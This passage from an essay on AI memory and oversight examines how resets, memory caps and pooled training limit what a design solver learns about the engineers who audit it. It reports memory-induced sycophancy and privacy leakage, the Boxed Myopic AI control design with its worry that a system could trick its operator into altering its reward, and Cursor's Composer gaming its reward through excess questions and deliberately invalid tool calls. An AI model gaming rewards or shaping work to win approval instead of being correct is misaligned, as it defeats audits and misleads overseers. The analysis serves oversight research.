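Refusing to discuss an attribute also revealed information about it. In runs where a filter blocked messages that stated an attribute outright, users without health insurance refused to discuss insurance in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for insured users. After a refusal, the model guessed "not covered" more often. Its guesses were right for 41 per cent of uninsured users, up from 27 per cent without a refusal, but for only 71 per cent of insured users, down from 90 per cent. Refusal therefore tended either to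 expose a sensitive fact or to leave the model with a false belief about the user. These are correlations, since the simulated users chose when to refuse.

A small pilot with real people had a similar result. Eight participants each held 30 sessions about their own lives, with memory switched on or off every five sessions. The researchers told them not to state any of eight attributes directly. Across all participants, the model correctly inferred an attribute for the first time in 31 cases with memory on and 7 with it off, and every participant had more such cases with memory on. For seven of the eight, the model got something right that the participant could not remember mentioning. A pilot this small can suggest the direction of the effect but not its size.

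The main results depend on how well a language model imitates a user. Claude could see the full profile and was told never to contradict it, whereas real users forget, lie and change jobs. It also wrote the requests to suit each profile, so the requests contained clues about the user. How often the simulated users refused to discuss something reflects what Claude treats as sensitive. The pattern does not depend on Claude alone, because the gap was even larger when Mistral Small 4 played the users.

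The experiment also covered only demographic attributes, and an engineer's tastes and blind spots matter more for a circuit solver. The engineer's choices among designs could plausibly create the same loop. Suppose the solver offers eight spacious designs because of a note that the engineer dislikes crowded boards. Whichever design the engineer picks, the system can record another choice of a spacious board. The note then looks better supported, even though the pick is not evidence about crowding, since no crowded board was offered.

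Kaneko and colleagues weakened the loop simply by instructing the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask users to confirm personal attributes unless the user had raised them in the current conversation. They compared this instruction with two ways of anonymising text, using Qwen and DeepSeek as assistants. A model rated each reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and for coherence, meaning how well it fitted what the user had said in earlier sessions.

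| Condition | Attributes inferred | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Memory, with the instruction | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Memory, users' messages anonymised | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Memory, summaries anonymised | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The instruction reduced leakage to the no-memory level and kept most of the benefit of memory. Anonymising removed more information but lost most of the gain in coherence. The instruction remained fairly effective against stronger readers, although the reduction was not statistically significant when Kimi K3 read Qwen's records. It does not affect what users would reveal to an assistant without memory, so leakage fell no further than 53 per cent.

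### Memories that turn up in the wrong place

An assistant that writes to other people can also pass on what it remembers. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten invented people who had 147 attributes each on average. Models had access to all of a person's memories while writing messages to recipients such as a landlord or a loan officer. For each task, the researchers labelled some attributes as necessary to share and others as inappropriate. They counted an attribute as leaked if a model revealed it even once in a task where sharing it was inappropriate. With five attempts per task, the share of leaked attributes ranged from 14.8 per cent for GPT-4o to 69.1 per cent for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o leaked the least partly because it shared little overall, including only 44 per cent of the information its tasks required.

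Such leaks accumulate with use. With one attempt per task, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1 per cent of attributes after one task and 9.6 per cent after 40. With five attempts per task, it had leaked 25.1 per cent after 40. If a reply reveals an attribute with probability $p$, then $n$ independent replies reveal it at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1 per cent, the probability over 40 replies is 33 per cent. The models in this test are more than a year old, so their exact scores are a poor guide to today's best models, but the arithmetic applies to any model that leaks occasionally. Training can also make the problem worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the same benchmark and found that fine-tuning a model for helpfulness can lead it to include private details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

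Pulipaka and colleagues tested how memories distort a model's answers. In 200 of their tests, the model had memories from one part of a user's life and a question about another, and it failed if the irrelevant memories affected its answer. In another 200, the answer should not have depended on who was asking, but the memories included the user's beliefs or self-image. The model failed if it deferred to them, and the researchers call this deference memory-induced sycophancy. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53 per cent on the first set and 97.8 per cent on the second.

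These rates describe hard cases, not everyday use. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a test as failed if any of three answers was bad. A model that gets 30 per cent of its answers wrong would fail about 66 per cent of such tests if its errors were independent. GPT-5.2 did best, with failure rates of 4 per cent for leakage and 59 per cent for sycophancy. The memories seem to cause much of the problem. When Pulipaka and colleagues swapped memories at random between tests, cross-domain failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12, and removing the memories substantially reduced sycophancy.

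In some of the sycophancy tests, the memories described the user as an expert and the model deferred to that expertise. The average failure rate in these tests was 92 per cent. A memory of any of the firm's 200 engineers would also describe an expert, in circuit design. If an engineer is wrong about how much heat a component can take, a solver with this weakness might go along with the error instead of flagging it.

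### Serving the user and winning approval

A solver can use what it remembers about an engineer to produce what the engineer needs or what the engineer will approve. This matters for Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits, because only the second use makes approval weaker evidence of quality. The same note can support both uses. Suppose the solver has stored a note that an engineer dislikes crowded boards. If crowded boards are hard to repair and the engineer has to repair them, the note helps the solver produce a better design. If the engineer tends to approve spacious boards without checking their temperature, the note also helps a design that overheats get approved.

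Filtering memories by relevance does not reliably prevent harmful uses of memory while preserving helpful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 questions that a model could answer well only by using its memories. Gemini 3 Pro failed 4 per cent of these, but it failed every sycophancy test. When the researchers passed on only memories whose wording closely resembled the question, sycophancy fell from 88 to 14 per cent, but failures on the questions that needed memory rose from 20 to 97 per cent. When another model selected the memories, leakage between domains fell from 50 to 31 per cent, but sycophancy hardly changed, probably because a user's opinion on a subject is relevant to a question about it.

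The firm could instead run the solver on the same specifications with and without the store, and have both the engineer and a simulator check the designs. Suppose 60 per cent of designs pass each check without memory, and the engineer approves 75 per cent with it. If the simulator's pass rate also rises to 75 per cent, the memory probably improved the designs. If it stays at 60 per cent, at least 15 of every 100 designs have the engineer's approval but fail in simulation. For qualities that a simulator can't score, the firm would need a second engineer about whom the solver has no notes, though that engineer might have different tastes or the same blind spots. Kaneko and colleagues' quality scores don't show whether memory made their assistants' advice more correct, because they are a model's ratings of how well replies served and suited the user.

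The firm could also store only the requirements an engineer has stated, such as a maximum board size or a supplier to avoid, and leave out picks and reactions. Storing these requirements mainly saves the engineer from typing them into every specification, and a colleague can read them and check the design against them. A history of picks is riskier because it shows which designs this engineer lets through. The instruction that worked so well against leakage bars the assistant from bringing up age or income but expressly allows it to use what the user "asked for, tried, or preferred". That rule is sensible for privacy, but it would let a solver use the knowledge that most weakens an audit.

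## How much do resets and memory limits close?

The firm can stop its solver from building up notes on the engineers by resetting it after every episode. Suppose it fixes a starting state before the first engineer submits a task, and all 10,000 episodes of that model version begin from it. If $S_k$ is the starting state of episode $k$, then $S_k = S_1$ for every $k$, and therefore

$$I(H; S_k) = I(H; S_1)$$

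The solver starts the last episode with exactly as much information about the engineers as it had at the start of the first, and none of it comes from what they typed or picked in earlier episodes. It may still have some information, because a reset also restores any facts about the engineers that are in the weights.

This holds only if the reset restores everything that can affect the next answer, including the solver's files and tool settings. It also requires that nobody edits the fixed state between episodes, that the input of a new episode contains no copy of old episodes, and that the solver cannot access any records of them. Companies often describe their commercial AI services as stateless when the services meet only some of these conditions.

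### How the past gets back in

Applications send requests to a language model and receive its answers through an interface called an API. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface to the Claude models as stateless, which means that the application has to send the whole conversation again with every new message. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement, in which each request is independent and the application passes the earlier messages back in. The chatbot therefore seems to the user to remember the conversation, even though the model retains nothing between messages.

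An application can also resend much more than today's conversation. The firm's software could attach an engineer's last 20 sessions to every specification while the model itself stayed stateless. In the chain rule, the growth would then appear in $I(H; C \mid S)$, the input's contribution, so an auditor who inspected only the model's servers would find the same starting state every time. The firm should therefore count anything its application adds automatically as part of the starting state, and reset the application too.

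Both companies can also store conversations for developers. Anthropic is testing threads, which let an application send only the new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. OpenAI's Responses interface stores answers for at least 30 days by default, and its Conversations interface keeps them until someone deletes them. A firm that wants a reset has to check which of these features its application uses.

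Logs are different because the model doesn't read them. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, or longer if it needs to comply with the law or protect its services. It does not train on API data unless the customer opts in. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs, with some exceptions. For example, OpenAI still keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child abuse material, and it can end the exclusion for particular models and customers to investigate severe risks.

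Keeping a log makes the reset reversible even if nobody reads it, because the firm could later change its policy and restore everything it thought it had discarded. Hidden caches can also outlast an episode. For example, OpenAI may store encrypted intermediate results from a prompt for up to 24 hours to save computation when the same text comes up again.

Apple's cloud servers for AI requests show how much work it takes to enforce a reset. *Private Cloud Compute* requires the servers to use personal data only to fulfil the user's request and to retain none of it after the response, even in logs or for debugging. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple is extending this to Google's data centres. A dedicated process handles the first reading of each request's network data. The system recycles the shared inference software after a short lifetime, presumably so that anything left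 over from one request can't survive for long. Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved, and Apple publishes the program files so outside researchers can inspect them.

Apple built these measures to protect users' data from attackers and its own staff, but they could also give a firm evidence that nothing survives an episode. They would not stop the firm's application from sending old conversations with the next request.

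### Inferring the same facts again

How much a reset achieves depends on how clearly the next specification reveals the same facts. If an AI system can tell from one specification where an engineer trained, deleting its notes achieves almost nothing.

Resets are most effective against faint cues. A solver that stored 101 independent hints, each right 55 per cent of the time, and went with the majority would be right about 84 per cent of the time. If it were reset after each hint, it would be right only 55 per cent of the time.

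This suits Kumar and Garrabrant's purpose. An engineer's notation can reveal a lot at once, but a tendency to overlook heat is more likely to emerge over a long series of choices. The engineer's picks are the most revealing choices, and a solver that starts afresh each time never receives them unless someone includes them in a later input.

### Boxed Myopic AI

An AI system can pursue reward only within the current episode and still learn from every episode. The clearest example is Boxed Myopic AI, a theoretical design from Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). It addresses the danger that a very capable system trained to maximise reward might seize control of whatever provides the reward. No one could run the design as written, because it would have to simulate the whole world, but Cohen and his colleagues hope that practical systems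 can borrow its features.

The system runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and all remaining rewards are zero. The system chooses its outputs to maximise reward in the current episode only. By the time those outputs can affect the outside world, the operator has already given all the reward for that episode, so the system has nothing to gain from power outside the room.

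Let $h_{<i}$ be the complete record of all episodes before episode $i$: the system's outputs, the operator's replies and the rewards. At the start of episode $i$, the system selects the most probable world-model, a program that predicts which replies and rewards will follow its outputs:

$$\hat\nu^{(i)} \in \arg\max_{\nu} \; w(\nu \mid h_{<i})$$

Here $w(\nu \mid h_{<i})$ is the probability of world-model $\nu$ given the record. The system then chooses the policy $\pi$, a rule for selecting outputs, that maximises the expected reward

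$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\hat\nu^{(i)}}\left[\,\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)} \;\middle|\; h_{<i}\right]$$

The sum counts rewards from only the $m$ steps of the current episode, but $h_{<i}$ covers every episode before it, so the system's knowledge accumulates across episodes. If the firm's engineers acted as operators, the system would start its last episode with a model fitted to all their earlier replies and rewards.

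The system also learns about a second person. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the outputs in its place. The system doesn't know what policy the mentor follows, so it assigns a probability to each candidate and updates these probabilities whenever the mentor acts. It calls on the mentor with probability

$$p = \min\{1, \eta \cdot \mathrm{IG}\}$$

where $\eta$ is a constant and $\mathrm{IG}$ is the information it expects to gain about the world and the mentor's policy together. The system is therefore more likely to call on the mentor when it expects to learn more about the mentor. This probability falls towards zero over time because the system starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. Its makers can eventually dismiss the mentor, but the system keeps what it has learned.

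None of this damages the safety proof, which is about the system's incentives rather than keeping it ignorant. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) explain in an extended version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, that the main risk is a wrong world-model. For example, the system might believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory contains, and that it could trick the operator into having someone change that number later. They call a world-model benign if the reward it predicts doesn't depend on outside events caused by the current episode's outputs.

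The design favours benign models by giving a lower initial probability to world-models that need more memory during an episode. Cohen and colleagues assume that an accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true model, because it has to track the outside world as well as the room. They then prove that the system eventually uses only benign models, with a probability that approaches 1 as the memory penalty increases. Their evidence for the assumption is preliminary. They compared ten simulated control tasks and found that larger environments tended to need larger neural networks.

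A benign model can still contain detailed knowledge of the operator, because it has to predict events in the room accurately and the operator is in the room. A full reset after each episode would undermine the proof, because the system would return to its initial probabilities every time and never learn which world-model was accurate. The 2021 design erases the computer's memory only in an emergency. If sensors detect a leak in the vacuum around the room, it wipes the memory and sets off explosives that destroy the whole installation.

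Episodic reward alone doesn't keep a system ignorant of people. Cohen and colleagues accept that their system has an incentive to give convincing solutions, and that its reward favours correct ones only as far as the operator can recognise them. They don't consider this kind of deception dangerous, because the system has no goals outside the room. They suggest that if a solution turns out to be faulty, a team of operators could ask the system for the best argument against its next proposal, and so become better judges. But the system also learns about the operators' judgement from their reactions during this process.

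The system's lack of outside ambitions doesn't protect the firm much, because a faulty board can do harm once an engineer has approved it, whether or not the system gains from it. Replacing the operator with a simulator wherever possible would be a better safeguard, because it would remove people's reactions from the record. Cohen and colleagues allow for an automated reward on simple tasks.

They also sketch a version that aims for correct answers. It has no reward and instead tries to improve the operator's forecasts of real events. This makes approval irrelevant, but the system still needs a model of the operator to predict how its text will change the operator's beliefs.

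Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed directly limiting what an AI system knows. Developers would first compress the system into the smallest program that can still learn well, then control what information it receives. They would restart it from a saved checkpoint so that it does not accumulate information across tasks. Boxed Myopic AI instead limits what a system has an incentive to do. The firm could combine restarts with episodic reward, but only for a solver that has finished learning before it enters service.

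### How small a cap has to be

Instead of erasing everything, the firm could let the solver keep a small store between episodes. A store of $B$ bits has only $2^B$ possible states, so if $M$ is its content,

$$I(H; M) \le B$$

No compression method can get around this limit, but identifying one person among eight billion takes only $\log_2(8 \times 10^9)$, or about 33 bits, which fits in five bytes.

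A fairly full profile needs only about twice as much. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* lists the possible values for each of its 24 attributes, including 12 age bands, 16 income bands, 87 birthplaces, 152 occupations and 234 places of residence. Multiplying all 24 numbers gives about $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ combinations. The base-2 logarithm of that is about 67, so any profile in the study can be stored in 67 bits, which fits in nine bytes.

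The lists of birthplaces, occupations and places of residence include only values that occur among the study's 300 users. But making a list ten times as long adds only 3.3 bits to the profile, which would still fit in ten bytes if all three lists were that much longer. Good compression would reduce the average size, because some values are more common than others and many attributes, such as personal and household income, are related.

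| What the store has to hold | Bits | Whole bytes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the firm's 200 engineers | 7.6 | 1 |
| Which of eight billion people | 33 | 5 |
| The 24 attributes of one person | 67 | 9 |
| One engineer's 50 picks, at most | 150 | 19 |
| All 10,000 picks, at most | 30,000 | 3,750 |

Ordinary memory features store text, which takes far more space. The ChatGPT memory "User likes Nirvana." takes up 19 bytes as plain text. The same space could hold two people's census profiles, or everything that an engineer's 50 picks could reveal. A cap of a few kilobytes could hold every pick made by all 200 engineers, though it might look strict to someone who thinks of memory as text.

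A cap works only if it is smaller than the information the firm wants to keep out. A cap of 66 bits would rule out some of the possible profiles, but it could still hold nearly all of the attributes. The firm would need a cap of seven bits or fewer to prevent the store from singling out any one of the 200 engineers. Even one bit can record whether an engineer prefers compact boards.

A store this small has little room for technical information. A list of 100 component values takes 200 bytes at two bytes each, and the same space could hold the census profiles of 23 people. A size cap that leaves room for useful engineering notes therefore does very little to keep out knowledge of people.

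A store may also give access to information it doesn't contain. If the weights already contain information about an engineer, the solver can use a name in the store to select it. The cap on the store is still correct, but it doesn't limit what is in the weights or in new input. The simulated users in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* typed about 250 words per session to assistants without memory, enough text to fill well over a hundred times the space that the 24 attributes need.

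### One cap per user or one for the whole system

A cap can apply to each user's store or to everything the system keeps between episodes. With a cap of $B$ bits per user, a system with $N$ users can hold $N \times B$ bits in total. At 19 bytes per engineer, the firm's system could hold 3,800 bytes, enough for all 10,000 picks. A service with a billion users could store all 24 attributes of every user in 8.4 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

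A cap on the system's total memory leaves less per person as more people use it. If the firm limited the entire store to 19 bytes, that would average 0.76 bits for each of its 200 engineers. For a service with a billion users, a total cap of one megabyte would average less than a hundredth of a bit per user. But a low average doesn't protect any particular person, because the system could use all 19 bytes to record one engineer's picks and store nothing about the other 199.

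A total cap also offers little protection against knowledge of what people have in common. If the engineers' traits are independent of one another, and $H_i$ stands for the facts about engineer $i$, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(H_i; M) \le B$$

This can fail when the engineers resemble one another. Suppose all 200 trained in the same department, which was equally likely to have taught its students to check for overheating or not. A single stored bit can then tell the solver one bit about every engineer, which adds up to 200 bits when counted person by person. A shared blind spot is also the most damaging kind to an audit, because a second engineer would miss the same fault.

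A cap per user limits how detailed any one profile can become, provided that the system can't store one person's information in another's space, while a cap on the whole system limits the total detail about different people. The firm could use both, but neither would stop the system from storing a one-bit fact about all the firm's engineers.

### Limits on time and content

A time limit on memory lets knowledge accumulate only up to a point. In the earlier board-style example, a solver that could use hints from only the three most recent sessions would be right about 90 per cent of the time, however long the engineer used it.

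The effect also depends on when the time limit starts. Anthropic's threads expire five minutes after the last request, so a thread in constant use can last much longer. Similarly, if the solver writes a new summary each week from last week's summary and the latest conversations, it can copy an old fact into a new file every week, and a 30-day limit on files would never remove that fact. The firm would have to date each fact by the episode it came from and delete it when that date is too old.

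Deleting only outdated information is even less effective against stable facts, and much of what people reveal, such as their birthplace or education, rarely changes. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* tested Mem0, a memory program that extracts facts from conversations and updates or deletes old ones. After 80 sessions, two assistants could correctly infer 58 and 63 per cent of users' attributes from its records, compared with 62 and 66 per cent when the system only added a summary after every session.

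The same study also tested a system that stored every summary but let the assistants read only the five most similar to the user's latest message. Compared with having no memory, this raised the share of attributes that the assistants could infer by 6 and 3 percentage points, rather than the 11 and 8 points seen when they could read every summary. Users revealed less under this limit, but the stored record still covered every session.

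Unlike limits on size or time, a limit on content can separate technical information from personal information. Drexler suggests a looser alternative to a full restart: letting a system keep the products of its tasks, such as theorems, digital circuits and mechanical designs, in a standard form. The standard form matters because it can remove an engineer's notation and drafting habits. Drexler also warns that it can be very hard to judge what a system might infer from its information.

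The firm would also need to decide which circuits to keep. If it stored every design an engineer picked, along with the seven rejected ones, the library would record the engineers' tastes. Storing only the designs that passed a simulator's tests would prevent the engineers' picks from influencing the library, though it could still reveal which kinds of circuit they ask for.

Rules that list what a memory store may keep are more reliable than rules that list what it must exclude. The study's anonymiser removed clues to the 24 attributes before storing a summary, but it was not told to remove a note that someone dislikes crowded boards. A safer store would have no free text and only a few fixed fields, such as a choice of eight maximum board sizes and a choice of four approved suppliers. Those two fields can hold $\log_2(8 \times 4)$, or 5 bits, which is too little to distinguish all 200 engineers.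 The firm would know exactly what the solver can store, and could decide for each new field whether its technical value justifies the extra information about people.

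## What does a system learn by pooling many users' data?

A solver that pools data from all 200 engineers can learn things that no single engineer's history would reveal. Suppose the engineers pick the first of the eight listed designs 20 per cent of the time, while chance alone would give 12.5 per cent. One engineer's 50 picks would then include about ten first-listed designs instead of six, and chance produces a total that high about one time in eleven. All 10,000 picks together would include about 2,000 instead of 1,250, an excess that chance would practically never produce. A system that had found this habit could get weak designs approved more often by listing them first.

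Pooled data can affect the solver in two ways. The solver can read a shared memory while its weights stay fixed, or the firm can use the data to update the weights.

### A memory that many users share

People in similar jobs repeat much of one another's work, so a shared memory can save effort. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built ShareMem, which keeps each user's preferences in a private store and puts procedures that worked in a common pool, along with the kinds of preference to look up before using them. A language model condenses each user's experience, under instructions to replace personal details with blanks, and then merges the result into the pool. At the circuit firm, the shared procedure for laying out a power supply might include a step to look up the engineer's preferred connector. The name of that connector would be in the engineer's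 private store.

Hu and colleagues tested ShareMem with and without the common pool, using four models. Sharing raised the rate of correct steps in web navigation by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points, average success on delivery, shopping and travel tasks by 1.3 to 2.5 points, and scores on a coding test by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Sharing helped most when users' own histories lacked relevant experience. In one web navigation test, it added 4.1 points when users had no earlier experience of the website, 1.3 points when they had such experience for about half of the tasks, and nothing when they had it for nearly all of them.

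The researchers also tried letting the agents read other users' preferences, with labels showing whose they were. With every model, this version scored lower on average than ShareMem, which withholds other users' preferences. In some of the failed tasks, agents had applied another user's preferences despite the labels and an instruction not to.

ShareMem's common pool can contain knowledge of people even if every personal detail is blank, because it records which preferences matter often enough to be worth looking up. Its contents also depend on what counts as success, since only fully successful attempts could add to the pool in the delivery, shopping and travel tests. If the circuit firm counted an engineer's pick as success, the pool would collect procedures for getting designs picked, which could include listing a design first. Letting a simulator judge success would avoid this, as it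 would with a library of circuits.

An agent with shared memory can also apply one person's conventions to someone else's work. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two kinds of agent, both running GPT-4o. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records and reuses past questions and solutions as examples. The other helps people in a Slack workspace and can see everyone's earlier conversations. The researchers wrote 34 conventions, each reasonable for the user who introduced it. In one case, a user asks the agent to count microbiology cultures as lab tests for a particular dashboard. A later user asks for the five most frequent lab tests and gets a list that includes cultures.

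Yang and colleagues used only later tasks that the agent could complete correctly without the earlier conversation. They then added that conversation to the shared memory and measured how often the result changed. They also tested a safeguard in which a language model rewrote each interaction to remove personal conventions before it was stored.

| Shared memory | Results changed, no safeguard | Results changed, with safeguard |
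|---|---|---|
| Slack conversations | 57% | 6% |
| eICU hospital records | 71% | 33% |
| MIMIC-III hospital records | 60% | 41% |

The researchers chose conventions that could cause errors and paired them with related tasks, so these rates don't measure how often such errors happen in ordinary use. They still show that a convention spreads easily once a related task comes up, at least with a model as old as GPT-4o.

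The safeguard worked poorly on the hospital records because it cleaned the text but not the stored code. If a user had asked for rounded costs, the rounding command stayed in the code and the agent copied it. Conventions that shaped a whole procedure were the hardest to remove. On MIMIC-III, the safeguard reduced errors caused by these conventions only slightly, from 44 to 41 per cent. A library of circuit designs could have the same problem, since deleting an engineer's comments would leave that engineer's habits in the layout.

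Users may not notice such errors. Without the safeguard, 98 per cent of the failures on the eICU records were wrong answers and 2 per cent were missing answers.

### Separating memories by owner

A shared memory can also reveal what someone is working on. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that serves a research group. The agent learns one member's methods for crystallography experiments and writes them into a shared "playbook". When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the agent may summarise the playbook and disclose unpublished work.

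Developers can reliably stop a system from showing one user's entries to another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments, called MemLeak, in which such leaks came from searching all users' memories at once. In tests with synthetic users, any one of three measures blocked the leak: giving each user a separate store, filtering the search by owner, or checking who owned each result before the model saw it.

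A filter keeps users' data separate only if every search uses it. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports that a memory program called AgentMemory failed to keep users' data separate in its tests. A later bug report found that a shared search function did not filter by agent. Separate stores make such mistakes less likely because a search would have to open another user's store to return anything from it.

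Ownership is harder to define for entries that combine many people's data. If the circuit firm's solver summarizes what all 200 engineers tend to pick, the summary has no single owner. Lin and colleagues recommend checking such summaries separately, taking into account all the entries behind them.

Removing one person's contribution from a summary later is also hard. Lin and colleagues describe a system called LinEra that deletes everything derived from a deleted source. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1 per cent of the messages erased 73 per cent of a model's notes when the model had written them from whole sessions, but 3.8 per cent when it had worked from four messages at a time. At the circuit firm, a summary based on all 200 engineers would have to be deleted as soon as any one of them withdrew.

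### Training on everyone's reactions

When a firm trains on pooled data, it can't filter the result by owner, because the weights have no separate entry for each person. Cursor trains its Composer model in this way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the process as it stood in March 2026:

1. Cursor serves the current version to programmers and records how they respond to its work.
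2. It turns these responses into rewards, using billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from each round.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the weights in light of the rewards, and makes the changes.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check that it has not become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

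Because a round takes only about five hours, nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. Data from older versions would make training harder and increase the risk of reinforcing a habit beyond the point where it helps.

Cursor ran an A/B test, giving different versions of Composer to different users. The improved version's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and its users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains could mean that more of the edits were correct or that users missed more of the errors, because Cursor counts a kept edit as a success in either case.

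Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Such questions are often useful, but the reward never discouraged asking too many, and Composer would have made fewer and fewer edits if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward. Composer had also learned to make deliberately invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding examples with invalid calls instead of penalising them.

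Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on real use gives a model more opportunities to exploit the reward, but argue that it also makes it harder for the model to succeed at this, because real users are trying to get things done and are less forgiving than a benchmark. That is a good argument for problems that users notice. But if Composer learned to write edits whose faults were harder to spot, more of its edits would stay in the code and fewer users would complain, so both of Cursor's measures would improve. To find the problem, Cursor would need tests that don't depend on users' reactions, such as the ones it runs before each release.

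Each version produced this way can still be stateless in use, in which case an auditor who tested it would find that it remembered nothing between episodes. Resets keep $I(H; S)$ constant while a version is in service, but $I(H; S)$ can increase from one version to the next because the company trains each version on reactions to the last. With a release every five hours, there could be more than 30 versions in a week.

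Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A model trained on reactions from millions of programmers learns mostly what those programmers have in common. If Cursor trained a version only on reactions from the circuit firm's 200 engineers, that version could learn their habits.

### Learning from follow-up messages

A company doesn't need ratings or carefully designed rewards to learn from its users. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on what people typed next. Their method uses the conversation so far, $x$, the model's reply, $y$, and the user's next message, $o$. It calculates how likely the model was to write each token of its reply, and how likely it would have been if it had already seen the user's next message. The training signal for token $y_i$ is

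$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before that token. For example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, the model adds an explanation, and the user complains. Suppose the first word of the explanation originally had a probability of 0.3, which falls to 0.1 once the model has seen the complaint. The signal is then $\log(0.1/0.3)$, or about −1.1, and training makes that word less likely.

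The model learns to give the reply it would have given if it had known the user's reaction in advance. This is a sensible way for a chatbot to learn what people want, but it is nearly the opposite of what the designers intended for a solver that is supposed to know little about its reviewers.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on about 50,000 examples from 14,000 real conversations. The open model Qwen3-8B improved on all five of their measures. Its score for following instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0 per cent, and its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test rose from 62.5 to 63.3. The main exception was the smaller Qwen3-4B. It improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval, where another model judges which of two replies is better, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult maths and coding prompts. This is only one small drop, but it shows that a model can write more appealing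 replies without getting better at technical work.

The replies in these conversations came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not from the models being trained. A company can therefore train a model on people's reactions to another company's system. At the circuit firm, a comment such as "too cramped, try again" would be enough to train on if the terms of service allowed it.

### The argument for pooling

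In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects developers to pool experience because systems that learn separately can't compete. His example is self-driving cars. Tesla was then making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware and used their combined driving experience to improve the software for all of them. A car that learned only from its own trips would be worse and less safe.

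When $N$ systems do similar work, pooling lets them gather experience $N$ times as fast and divides the cost of training by $N$. A solver that learned from only one engineer at the circuit firm would need 200 versions to learn from as many picks as a pooled solver does in one. Pooling also reduces the need for supervision, because people have to explain each new situation only once instead of once per system. If the developers promptly correct each new error, any particular system has at most a $1/N$ chance of being the one to encounter it, or one in 200 at the firm.

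Central training also has a safety advantage, because developers can test an update before they release it. If 200 solvers each learned from their own engineers, the firm would have to check 200 different systems, all changing while in use.

Drexler's argument about errors applies only to those that someone notices. If all 200 engineers overlook the same kind of overheating, nobody will report it. If the firm trains on the designs they pick, it will count the faulty ones as successes. Unlike Kumar and Garrabrant, who aim to keep AI systems ignorant of people, Drexler thinks good models of what people approve of could make AI safer. But he warns that advanced systems will have many opportunities to please the people they harm.

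The benefits he describes don't require data about people's reactions. A self-driving car learns mostly about roads and traffic. The circuit firm could pool simulator results and measurements from finished boards, and leave out the engineers' picks. The pooled data would still contain some information about the engineers, because the firm builds only the boards they approve.

### Why opting out protects so little

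A system can use colleagues' data to predict the preferences of an engineer who refuses to share any. Suppose 41 of the firm's engineers write "4u7" for 4.7 microfarads, and one of them opts out. Of the other 40, 32 usually pick compact boards. A solver trained on their picks can predict that the remaining engineer also prefers compact boards, with an 80 per cent chance of being right if that engineer is typical of the group. If the engineer had taken part and did prefer compact boards, the figure would have been 33 out of 41, or 80.5 per cent, so opting out changed the estimate by half a percentage point.

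In the chain rule, the colleagues' data becomes part of the starting state $S$, and the clue arrives later in the input $C$. If compact and cool-running boards are equally popular in the firm, the solver can't tell from $S$ alone which this engineer prefers. Once the engineer types "4u7", the solver gains 0.28 bits of information about the preference. A reset after the episode deletes the guess but not the association behind it, so the solver can make the same guess next time.

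Opting out is more useful to people who differ from their colleagues. If only one engineer tends to overlook a certain fault, nobody else's picks will reveal it. Opting out also matters more in small groups. If one of the firm's four motor-controller specialists opts out, the solver loses a quarter of its data on that group. If all 41 engineers who write "4u7" opted out, the solver could not learn the association from their picks, so each engineer's protection depends largely on whether the others opt out too.

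### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one contribution can affect a result. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. To achieve it, a developer adds random noise during training or to the published result. Let $M$ be the procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in only one record. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $O$ of possible results,

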